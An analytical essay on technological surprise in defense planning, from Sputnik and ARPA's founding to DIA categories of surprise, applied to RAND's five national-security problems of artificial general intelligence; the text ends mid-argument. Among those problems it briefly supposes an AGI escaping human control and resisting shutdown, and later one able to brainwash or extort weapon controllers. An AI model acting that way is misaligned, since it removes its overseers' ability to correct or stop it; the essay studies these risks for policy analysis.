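# Technological surprise in defense planning and its application to artificial general intelligence

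## Sputnik and the mission of preventing technological surprise

A country suffers technological surprise when the existence, timing or use of a technology catches it unprepared. A strategic surprise is one large enough to overturn planning assumptions and force a major change of policy, whether or not it involves technology. RAND, an American research institute, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Defense analysts now apply the idea of technological surprise to AGI because it might arrive suddenly and give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put this possibility first among AGI's national security problems.

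Preventing technological surprise became a planning aim in the United States after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Four months later the Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which became the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1972. Records of the time support only part of the usual account, in which Sputnik took the United States by surprise and the government founded ARPA so that this would not happen again. The government had expected a Soviet satellite, and the directive that founded ARPA does not mention surprise.

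### The launch and the American reaction

Sputnik was an aluminum sphere 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds, circled the earth about every 100 minutes and transmitted a beep. The satellite had no immediate military use, but the rocket that launched it did. On 26 August the Soviet news agency had reported the first successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and many Americans had dismissed the report as propaganda. A rocket that could lift a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, so the beep, which anyone with a radio could hear, was evidence that the August report was true. The Soviet Union had also surprised American intelligence in 1949, when it tested its first atomic bomb three years earlier than estimated.

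Matters got worse on 3 November, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik II, which weighed over 1,100 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the Navy's Vanguard rocket blew up on the launch pad. The Army finally launched a 31-pound satellite, Explorer I, on 31 January 1958. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, blames much of the damage on the uneven American response. Officials had encouraged the public to expect that America would be first, then played down the Soviet feat as simple rocket science, which sounded like sour grapes.

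*The Sputnik surprise*, DARPA's short history of the launch, includes Lyndon Johnson's later recollection of his "profound shock" on realizing that another nation might achieve technological superiority over the United States. Johnson was Senate majority leader at the time. President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota", but few believed him. He wrote years later that the intensity of public concern had been the most surprising thing about Sputnik.

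### Who expected a satellite

The United States and the Soviet Union had both publicly promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a program of joint research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced its plan in July 1955, and the Soviet Union followed soon after.

American intelligence agencies then tracked Soviet progress, and Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* reconstructs their forecasts from declassified documents. In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for the president and his advisers, forecast that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence moved the date up to late 1956 or early 1957, assuming the Soviets spared no expense. According to a second estimate, in March 1957, the Soviet Union could launch that year and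 would probably make a major effort to be first. In May Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Eisenhower about evidence from U-2 spy planes of activity at a second missile site, Tyuratam. Some analysts linked this activity to preparations for a satellite.

The analysts lacked a launch date. On 5 July Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to give a probability for the timing. According to a report of 17 July, a Soviet scientist had promised a launch in September or October, but on 30 September, four days before the launch, the CIA circulated a report that gave the impression that nothing was imminent. According to the CIA's current description of its Sputnik papers, the Office of Scientific Intelligence reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. That is hard to reconcile with Dulles's letter, which passed on the same office's analysis about a week later.

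Ryan and Keeley explain the gap by distinguishing strategic warning, knowing that an adversary plans or is able to do something, from tactical warning, knowing when. Eisenhower had strategic warning. A 1958 CIA review made a more modest claim, that analysts had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would. Herbert Scoville, who had run the CIA's scientific intelligence, told trainees in 1961 that the agency had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", since it had few hard facts to persuade anyone with. Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. That verdict suits the CIA, which published their article in its own journal, but the forecasts they cite date from before the launch, and they include passages that embarrass the agency as well as favorable ones.

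Some people had also foreseen the political shock long before. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), written to a three-week deadline, argued that a satellite was feasible and estimated that the United States could launch one in 1951. Nine months later one of the contributors, Jimmy Lipp, asked readers to imagine "the consternation and admiration that would be felt here" if it turned out that another nation had already launched one. Another RAND study, from 1947, raised the prospect of satellites that could send pictures back to earth. By May 1955 the National Security Council had written the importance of satellites for national prestige into the policy that Eisenhower approved, and his adviser Nelson Rockefeller called the matter a race that the country must not lose.

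Eisenhower did not want a space race. His administration chose Vanguard over an Army proposal that could have been ready about a year sooner, although two of Vanguard's rocket stages were still under development. Vanguard was unclassified and had better scientific instruments, and choosing it kept the more urgent missile work secret and separate. A peaceful satellite would also help establish the right to fly over other nations' territory in space, clearing the way for reconnaissance satellites. After Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower kept quiet about the U-2 flights, although they had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. The public therefore heard his reassurance without the evidence, as did most of Congress, because the CIA had briefed only a handful of senior members.

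Sputnik was thus a poor example of technological surprise for the president. He knew that the satellite was coming, roughly when, and what prestige was at stake, but he misjudged the fear it would cause. For the country, it was a strategic surprise because it forced policy changes he had not planned. Within months he brought a science adviser and a science advisory committee into the White House, and the Pentagon sped up the Polaris missile submarine. Lehman adds that the National Science Foundation's budget rose by 271 percent in one year. He also links Sputnik to the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis and, in the end, the Soviet collapse. Those events had many other causes, and the case that Sputnik contributed to them is much weaker than the case that it changed American science policy.

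### ARPA and Directive 5105.15

Neil McElroy, a businessman, became Secretary of Defense five days after the launch. The Army, Navy and Air Force were running rival missile and satellite programs, and in November McElroy proposed to put the most advanced work under a single agency in his own office. The services fought the plan, fearing for their budgets and their control of future weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff refused in writing to concur. The Air Force set up its own space directorate, which McElroy forced it to withdraw. Eisenhower sided with McElroy. In his State of the Union message on 9 January 1958, he complained of "jurisdictional disputes" among the services and announced that one organization would take over antimissile and satellite technology. On 7 February, McElroy issued Directive 5105.15, which established ARPA.

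The directive's stated purpose is to provide an agency for "the direction or performance" of certain advanced research and development projects. ARPA was to take on whatever projects the Secretary designated, individually or by category. It could direct work inside the department and sign contracts with companies, universities and individuals, and with the Secretary's approval it could acquire or build laboratories. The short text does not mention surprise, Sputnik, the Soviet Union or foreign technology. Congress authorized advanced research projects of this kind five days later, in a section of a military construction law, and that section does not mention surprise either.

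ARPA's founders may have wanted to prevent technological surprise even though the phrase is missing. Herbert York, ARPA's first chief scientist, remembered McElroy saying that he wanted an agency to make sure that no important work went undone because it fitted nobody's mission. Eisenhower's January message included a call to "anticipate and achieve the unimagined weapons of the future". Roy Johnson, the General Electric executive who became ARPA's first director, argued for enough research to guard against another Sputnik in space. These aims are close to preventing surprise. But when McElroy explained his hopes for the agency to York and another official, he talked about ending duplicate space projects, restraining the services' ambitions and having somewhere to put research that the services did not want. This suggests that ARPA was primarily a remedy for rivalry inside the Pentagon, and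 that Sputnik made the remedy politically possible.

### The first assignments and the loss of space

Space projects dominated ARPA's first full budget of about half a billion dollars. Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction* to the book *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* lists three original assignments from the president: space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. DARPA's *ARPA is born* gives the third as solid propellants for rockets. The lists may differ because they refer to different dates, since the Pentagon did not publicly announce ARPA's test-detection program, VELA, until May 1960.

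The missile defense program, DEFENDER, was the agency's largest of the decade. According to Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, ARPA paid for large electronically steered radars, over-the-horizon radars, high-energy lasers and a very fast interceptor missile. It also studied how American missiles might get through a Soviet defense. Under VELA, researchers developed satellites to detect nuclear explosions in space and the atmosphere, and seismic methods to detect them underground. The satellites helped make the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 verifiable.

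ARPA kept the space program only briefly. Eisenhower wanted a civilian agency to explore space, and he approved ARPA's first space projects in March 1958 on the understanding that some might move to one. Congress created NASA that summer. Over the next two years, most of the space work went to NASA or back to the services, about half of ARPA's staff left, and the budget fell to just over $200 million. Johnson, who had promoted a military space program that included a moon base, left disillusioned. York came to see the loss as lucky. He said that if the space programs had stayed, the agency would have had no room for its later work, including the Internet.

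### From preventing surprise to creating it

Windham and Van Atta date the role of "preventing technological surprise" to the early 1960s. In 1961, under Jack Ruina, the first scientist to direct the agency, ARPA began funding smaller programs in materials science, information technology and behavioral science with that general aim. One of them led to the ARPANET, the basis of the Internet. But in the second chapter of the same book, Van Atta, writing alone, says that preventing surprise was part of ARPA's mission from the start. DARPA's *Strategic Vision* also calls it the "original mission". The wording of the directive supports the later date, as do ARPA's first assignments, which were large and specific jobs.

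The men who ran the agency also disagreed about whether preventing surprise was really its mission, as interviews with several of them in the mid-1970s showed. General Austin Betts, director in 1960, could not remember ever treating it as a serious mission and thought that such phrases existed to impress Congress. Robert Sproull, director from 1963 to 1965, called it the heart of the mission. He had in mind surprises such as the Soviets building a laser before Americans knew that lasers existed. He said that guarding against them took a budget of around $300 million and a willingness to make one mistake after another.

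Ruina thought the idea foolish, although the programs he started are the ones historians now classify under it. A rival's experiment might come as a surprise, he said, but no country had ever suddenly revealed a working weapon system that the other side could not have. Eberhardt Rechtin, director from 1967 to 1970, first tried to revive the mission but later came to a view similar to Ruina's. He said a country could surprise its rival with something like Sputnik, but would then need three to ten years to make the new technique militarily effective, and the rival could find a counter in that time. Both men were recalling this years later, and had worked with very different budgets. Their objection does not rely on their memories, though, and the argument about AGI depends largely on whether a sudden advance in AI would leave rivals that much time.

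In practice, preventing surprise led easily to creating it. An agency that wants to know whether an adversary could build a new device has to fund research on the device, and if the research succeeds, its own side has the device first. In the 1970s DARPA deliberately set out to create surprise, with programs on stealth aircraft, precision weapons and drones meant to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Van Atta counts this among the reasons for the agency's success: "Create surprise; don't just seek to avoid it". But Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, and his civilian colleagues appear to have feared that radical new American weapons would upset a stable balance with the Soviet Union.

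DARPA's public wording has moved the same way. In *Strategic Vision*, the agency said its mission had evolved from preventing surprise to both preventing it for the United States and creating it for adversaries. Arati Prabhakar, who became director in 2012, instead described creating surprise as the core mission "then and now" in DVIDS's *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success*, a military news report. In *Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*, Walker (2018), then DARPA's director, told Congress that the agency dated back to a commitment by Eisenhower that the United States would be "the initiator of strategic technological surprise". An earlier version of DARPA's website described the mission as "to create and prevent strategic surprise", as if strategic and technological surprise were the same thing. The current site says the agency's enduring mission since 1958 has been "to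 create technological surprise for U.S. national security". It mentions prevention a few lines later, in a promise never again to face a "strategic technical surprise".

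## What counts as a technological surprise

Military commanders, intelligence officials and scientists met in 2009 to discuss how to avoid technological surprise, and found that they had no standard definition of it. The report of the meeting, the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, therefore lists four types from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA): a rare breakthrough in science or engineering, the unveiling of a rival's secret progress, progress that comes earlier than expected, and a new use of existing technology. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research, adopts the same list.

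### Breakthroughs and secrets

The 2026 committee uses stealth aircraft as its example of a breakthrough. The Soviet Union had built its air defenses around increasingly capable radar, and in the 1970s the US Air Force and DARPA began a secret program to develop aircraft that could evade it. The program produced the F-117 Nighthawk, which played a decisive part in the Gulf War of 1991. But stealth drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. The Soviet Union had the basic science but didn't know what the Americans were doing with it, so stealth is a case of secret progress as well as a breakthrough.

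The committee's example of secret progress was the breaking of Enigma, the machine that enciphered German radio messages in the Second World War. The British broke the cipher with the help of a machine called the Bombe. They used the intelligence sparingly, so that Germany would not notice, and kept the Bombe secret until the mid-1970s. This example fits the definition poorly, because Britain would have lost its advantage by unveiling its progress. The DIA gave a better example. At the end of the Cold War, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had never stopped making biological agents, although it had promised more than 21 years earlier to stop.

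The participants in the 2009 meeting also divided a surprise into stages, which fit Enigma better. Someone develops a technology, an adversary decides on a hostile act, the adversary uses the technology, and the target discovers the use. The participants thought that the target's chance to respond depended on the time between use and discovery. For Enigma, this interval lasted beyond the end of the war. They thought such intervals were growing, particularly in cyberspace.

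### How early the Soviet bomb was

The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, is a clear case of progress that came earlier than expected. Accounts of how early it came range from a few months to "at least five years." *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), gives the highest figure, measured against intelligence estimates, and cites a memorandum that CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent to President Truman on 6 July 1948.

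The memorandum does not support that figure. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date and nearly four years before the most probable one.

American agencies stuck to these dates. A joint assessment in July 1949 reached much the same conclusion (Burr 2009). CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, adding, "I don't think we were taken by surprise". He could say so only by counting from the earliest date. The chairman then read out the most probable date, and a senator called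 it a "very bad mis-estimate".

Part of the error came from projecting Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience, which the memorandum says was necessary because the state of the Soviet project could not be determined. That experience was a poor guide because the Soviets were spying on the American program, which saved them a year or two. The DIA's list includes the general point that technology obtained from others often explains progress that comes earlier than expected.

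By Burr's account, the Soviets still had very few usable bombs at the end of 1951 and began large-scale production only in 1953. The political effects came much sooner. By April 1950 American officials had drafted NSC 68, a report that called for a massive increase in military spending, and Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South. A new weapon can therefore change what governments are willing to do years before its owner has an arsenal.

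### New uses of old technology

Surprise can come from how a military organizes its equipment, even when the equipment is no better than its opponent's. When Germany invaded France in 1940, its advantage came from grouping tanks in divisions with mechanized infantry and air support, and concentrating them against weak points in the French line. The heavy tanks for which Germany later became known, beginning with the Tiger, did not reach the field until 1942.

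Drones in Ukraine are a more recent case. Companies had developed small quadcopters for hobbyists and aerial photographers, and soldiers used them for reconnaissance, spotting for artillery and dropping grenades. This gave small units a kind of air power, and armies had to rethink how they protect their troops. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect surprising uses of existing technology to be more common than new technologies that appear suddenly, because so much research is now open. The 2026 committee adds that the soldiers' improvisation relied on materials, controls and communications that others had developed long before.

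The committee believes that investment in science and technology is particularly suited to dealing with breakthroughs and early progress. If so, the agency that the United States created after Sputnik to fund advanced research is a weaker remedy for a rival's secrets and for clever adaptations of things anyone can buy.

### When a surprise is strategic

The DIA's list classifies surprises by cause, regardless of size. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a large surprise, which they call a strategic technological surprise, as a technology-related development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and thereby requires a major response. It must also surprise a decision maker responsible for the relevant policy, so a development can qualify even if experts had expected it for years.

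The definition covers everything from a technology's discovery to effects that appear decades later, and it does not require an adversary. Asbestos is one example, since it worked well in industry and turned out much later to cause cancer. The definition is too broad for most defense planning, because almost every important technology eventually upsets somebody's assumptions.

If a surprise is strategic only when it leads to a major response, the people who respond help determine whether it was strategic. Langan Riekhof and Lin accept this and call it "a somewhat discretionary decision".

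How much discretion there is in calling a development a strategic surprise depends on what "requires" means. It can mean that the development makes a response necessary, whether or not a government responds, or only that it provokes one. In the first sense, the Soviet bomb was a strategic surprise as soon as it worked, because it ended the American monopoly. In the second, it became one when the United States responded with rearmament and the hydrogen bomb. Langan Riekhof and Lin use both senses. The second helps explain Sputnik, where the public reaction mattered more than the satellite, but it would let a government avoid strategic surprise by ignoring a real threat, or create one by panicking over a small threat. Planners need the first sense because they have to judge a development before anyone has reacted to it.

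One test of the definition is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin present R1 as an instructive example, and it clearly meets their first condition. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, partly because US export controls limited its access to the most advanced chips. Chinese engineers worked around the shortage by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had. Engineers had known the technique for decades, but it had become less common as computing power became cheap.

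R1 did not shock most AI researchers. Academic papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, but officials did not talk often enough to the people who followed it. In the DIA's terms, the surprise came from early progress and a new use of an existing technique, and little of it came from secrecy.

It is less clear that R1 was a strategic surprise. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the shock in Washington, but they do not identify a major policy that the United States adopted in response. Their evidence supports calling R1 a technological surprise for policymakers, while calling it strategic relies heavily on how strongly those policymakers felt about it.

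### Why warnings fail

Officials often have good information before a surprise and don't believe it. Early in the Second World War, Britain received a mostly accurate report describing two kinds of German radar, the development of large rockets, and an experimental station at Peenemünde. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence, recalls in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* that many people thought the Germans had planted the report, because they believed no one person could have known so much.

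Michael Handel of the US Naval War College described a paradox that helps to explain such disbelief: "The greater the risk, the less likely it seems". An audacious plan looks so foolish that the victim does not prepare for it, which makes the plan less risky. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, applies the paradox to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year in advance, and in July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training for parts of it. Officials accepted that the planning and training were real but reasoned that Hamas could not get far against an alert Israeli army. That was probably true, but they did not consider what Hamas could do if the army was not alert. The attack was not mainly a technological surprise, but the same reasoning can lead a strong country to dismiss a weapon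 that seems beyond a rival's means.

Analysts also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, a habit known as mirror imaging. The 1948 estimate of the Soviet bomb relied on Western experience, and the experts who underestimated DeepSeek assumed that the way to make progress was always better hardware. Deception can strengthen such assumptions, since it is easiest to mislead people by confirming what they already believe.

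Even accurate information may not reach the right people. Before the Soviet test, CIA agents had learned details about the production in Germany of distilled calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the estimates did not take this into account. Participants in the 2009 meeting also complained of a shortage of expertise. They said the number of scientific and technical intelligence analysts with postgraduate degrees in those fields had fallen by a factor of five in recent decades.

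Attention is also a problem. Most scientific intelligence in 2009 dealt with the next five years, because the armed forces wanted to protect the equipment they already had. Threats five to ten years away received too little study, even though the forces would have needed to start preparing for them, since a major new weapon system took about 20 years to procure. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that leaders busy with current events neglect unlikely dangers, as they did with warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19. When investigators later look only for failures of warning, the leaders who made no preparations escape blame.

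### Prediction against flexibility

Governments can respond to frequent warning failures by trying to improve warnings or by preparing to recover from surprises they did not predict. Handel favored better warning, at least for technology. In *Technological Surprise in War* (1987), he wrote that countries had almost never managed to prevent strategic surprise but that "technological surprise can be averted" by good intelligence work. One plausible reason for the difference is that a leader can decide to attack at short notice and tell almost nobody, whereas a new weapon usually takes years of research and testing, which leave more evidence.

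One of Handel's cases is chaff, strips of metal that aircraft drop to confuse enemy radar. The National Academies committee retells it in its 2026 report. German scientists understood chaff and had tested something similar, but Germany stopped the program for fear that Britain would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against Germany. Handel called the German decision an "ostrich-like irrational policy" and blamed it for Germany's loss of the defensive battle over its own territory. He concluded that the logic of science leads several countries to the same important weapons at the same time, so a country should assume its enemy knows as much as it does.

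The British had the same fear. According to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, tests by early 1943 had shown that chaff would work very well, but the government held it back until the bombing of Hamburg that July because Germany might use it against British radar. Britain's delay did much less harm than Germany's because Britain had only postponed using chaff, while Germany had stopped working on it. A British planner who followed Handel's rule would have wrongly assumed that Germany was still developing chaff. The rule is safer than complacency, but it can lead a country into an arms race with a rival that isn't competing.

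Meir Finkel, a colonel in the Israeli army, trusts prediction much less. In *On Flexibility*, Finkel (2011) argues that armies depend too heavily on intelligence and on forecasting the next battlefield, and that this approach generally fails. He agrees that technological surprise depends more on an enemy's capabilities than on its intentions, but still considers such surprise quite likely. One reason is that when one side builds a weapon to meet an expected threat, the other side changes its plans in response, so the threat is no longer the one predicted.

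An army may also know about a weapon and still misjudge its effect. In the first chapter of *On Flexibility*, Finkel draws on Efraim Kam, a scholar of surprise attack, to distinguish this from not knowing that the weapon exists. The United States did not know about the torpedo Japan used at Pearl Harbor. Israel knew about Egypt's Sagger anti-tank missile before the 1973 war but was surprised by how the Egyptians used it, so a spy's report that Egypt had the missile would not have prevented the surprise.

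Finkel's alternative is to build armies that recover quickly, with adaptable doctrine and equipment, commanders who are free to improvise, and a fast way to spread lessons. According to Marcus's (2014) review of the book, Finkel grades recovery on four levels. At the highest, an army recovers completely and devises its own response. At the second, it neutralizes the damage without devising a response, and at the third it only reduces the damage. An army that cannot even do that has failed. Finkel applies this scale to seven historical cases, four of them successes. Israeli tank commanders in 1973 changed their tactics fairly quickly when they encountered the Egyptian missiles. Soviet forces in Afghanistan adapted badly because rigid doctrine and centralized command left soldiers little freedom.

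Finkel also counts Germany's response to chaff as a success, although Handel blamed the same surprise for a German defeat. After Hamburg, some German night fighters stopped relying on radar and looked for bombers by eye against the light of the raid, a method called Wild Boar. In the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a German radar operator recalls spotting a British bomber over Berlin this way with his crew, and says that radar had "nothing to do with our success that night". But British jamming was still disrupting German defenses in the last year of the war. Germany recovered from the first shock but lost the longer contest, so the case supports Finkel on adaptation and Handel on the consequences of neglecting research.

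Flexibility also takes time to work. Finkel treats the French collapse in 1940 as a failure to adapt, but France had only about six weeks, and even a more flexible army might not have recovered. The Israel Defense review *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel* argues that his conclusions should not weaken the effort to know the enemy, since such knowledge makes surprise less likely. Finkel's cases show that some armies recovered from surprises that intelligence had not prevented, but not how many surprises intelligence did prevent, which are much harder to find in the historical record.

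The 2026 National Academies committee agrees with Finkel that prediction cannot prevent every technological surprise. It concluded that governments can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and found that current scholars agree surprise is unavoidable. That finding overstates the agreement, since the same chapter describes a "revisionist" school that still believes better intelligence and decision making can prevent surprise. The committee also says that mitigating surprise takes exactly the same approach as preventing it. Finkel's work suggests otherwise, because money spent on analysts and sensors is not available for spare equipment or for training officers to improvise, and an army that trusts its forecasts has less reason to pay for either.

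Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend both trying to foresee surprises and preparing to respond to them. They want scientists to work through a rival's problems under the rival's constraints, which might have drawn attention to the software methods that Chinese engineers used. They also want governments to rehearse responses and to appoint someone to argue for preparing for unlikely events. The right balance depends on the kind of surprise. Better use of existing evidence might have corrected the estimate of the Soviet bomb, but the soldiers who first met armed hobby drones in Ukraine mostly needed to adapt fast, which works only if the victim can still fight after the first attack.

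## RAND's five problems and the case for a sudden advantage

On 25 March 2025, a month after he and Joel Predd published their RAND paper on AGI, Jim Mitre presented its argument to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The subcommittee's members had just met privately with DARPA and Cyber Command, according to The Washington Times (2025), which reported on the hearing. In his written testimony, which shares the paper's title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading AI lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.

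Mitre called AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and argued that the consequences were serious enough to plan for anyway. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay introducing RAND's research on the subject, Mitre and Predd add that a country that assumes otherwise risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

### The five problems

The first problem is that AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon, a capability that gives its first holder a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which one side exploits so many weaknesses in the other's computer defenses that the victim cannot launch a cyberattack in return. He borrowed the phrase from nuclear strategy. The analyst Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a splendid first strike destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, including its submarines and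 mobile launchers.

A wonder weapon could take other forms. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk Mitre gave in June 2025, mentions a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out. Mitre said then that no such tools existed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists more candidates, including huge coordinated drone swarms, defenses that could stop a nuclear attack, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. It draws these from the RAND paper and from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*.

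The second problem is a systemic shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. Widespread adoption might change whether hiding is easier than finding, whether a few precise weapons beat many crude ones, and whether commanders should centralize control. Countries that managed these changes well would gain influence, even without a wonder weapon.

The third problem is that AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides nonexperts through making a dangerous weapon, such as a virulent computer virus. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he expects AI agents to help with some of the work too. The fourth is that AGI might escape human control and pursue its own aims in world affairs, perhaps resisting attempts to turn it off. The fifth is instability, since countries racing toward AGI might start the war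 they fear, even before anyone has built AGI.

Only the first problem depends on a sudden change. It also depends on one country keeping the technology to itself, while the third arises when the technology spreads. The same model could cause both, one after the other.

### How surprise enters the argument

Mitre's written testimony uses the phrase "sudden emergence" and never the word "surprise". In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre lists "technological surprise" among the contingencies the government should plan for, and explains it as a case in which "the Chinese get ahead". That is narrower than the defense planner's idea. Mitre points out in the same video that governments are not the ones developing this technology, so an American company could surprise Washington as easily as a Chinese one could.

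The million programmers could involve all four types of surprise that the Defense Intelligence Agency distinguishes. The model would be a breakthrough, and it would probably come earlier than many officials expected. It would involve secret progress if the lab had tested it for months before announcing it, or if a rival's lab never announced it. It could also be put to a new use if a company sold it for writing software and an intelligence agency used the same skills to break into foreign networks.

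In Mitre's version the lab announces a *forthcoming* model, so the government has some warning. But officials would learn from the announcement only that the programmers exist, and could still misjudge how a rival would use them, as Israel misjudged how Egypt would use its anti-tank missiles in 1973.

This is also where AGI differs most from nuclear fission. When German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom, physicists in several countries saw that it might lead to a bomb. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Most Valuable Takeaways for AI From the Manhattan Project* quotes Robert Serber, who worked on the American bomb: "the possibilities were immediately obvious to any good physicist". Robert Oppenheimer reportedly had a crude design on his blackboard within a week. The physicists then ran into practical obstacles, the first being that almost all natural uranium is an isotope that does not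 split easily, and the first test came more than six years after the discovery.

Nobody has identified a comparable path from the science of AGI to a particular weapon. A government in 1939 could at least ask how close its rivals were to a uranium bomb, but a government worried about AGI does not know which weapon to ask about. Mitre wants the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", and he and Predd describe the threshold for AGI itself as "unknown, potentially unknowable". Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found enough technical uncertainty to allow incompatible pictures of the future.

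AGI would give one country a sudden, lasting advantage only if four conditions held: AGI arrives suddenly, it yields a decisive capability, the country can field that capability quickly, and its lead lasts. Even if AGI arrives suddenly, the other three conditions are open to serious objections.

### Whether the weapon would be decisive

Cyberattacks have a poor record as strategic weapons. Another RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), gives three reasons. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, to work around complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Sulmeyer argues that AI will make strategic cyberattacks considerably more feasible, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

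A million programmers would end that shortage but would help less with predicting an attack's effects. Prediction matters more for a splendid first strike than for ordinary attacks. Spying can go well even if one network in ten stays closed, but an attacker who leaves a tenth of the enemy's cyber forces working can expect retaliation.

The same point weakens an argument that AI favors attackers. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, the best models may become so expensive to run that defenders cannot use them to check all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This gives the attacker an advantage in espionage or sabotage, but not in a splendid first strike, where the attacker must also cover every system.

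Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not disable the country. He accepts that AGI might find weaknesses far better than people do, but says it would have no reliable way across an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm crossed an air gap to damage Iranian centrifuges, but crossing one gap after years of preparation is much easier than crossing all of them on the same day.

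Even a perfect cyber strike of the kind Mitre describes would prevent only cyber retaliation, and a victim with nuclear weapons could still use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense, and that neither is likely. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Mitre and Predd helped edit.

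A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds of success. The defender could worsen the attacker's odds with decoys or by choosing at random. If a general decides by flipping a coin in a private room, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out. The odds would also have to be extremely good. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that a strike that destroyed 95 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to do unacceptable damage to the United States.

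Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon replies that a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle small bombs into its rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed.

Fearon argues that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to destroy all work on it at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is his reply to believers in wonder weapons, some of whom would say he underestimates what a superhuman intelligence could invent. It is a fair objection to unlimited speculation, but it does not establish the limits of what AGI could do. Fearon admits that he is "not sure what could be done" about an AGI able to brainwash or extort the people who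 control the weapons.

Fearon's case is weaker for wars that stay below the nuclear level. He accepts that AGI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also says that a country could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if it could clear all enemy intrusions from its own systems while shutting down the enemy's command networks. Mitre similarly testified that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance "in key theaters". A weapon might decide a war over an island even if it were no use for conquering a nuclear power. So although Fearon rejects Mitre and Predd's first problem as a reason for an arms race, their views on these smaller wars are similar.

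### How quickly anyone could field it

Mitre's second problem contains an objection to his first. To support the second, he cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, for the lesson that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. On this view, the country whose lab built AGI could fall behind a country whose armed forces reorganized faster. Germany's tank divisions beat an army with comparable tanks in 1940 for a similar reason.

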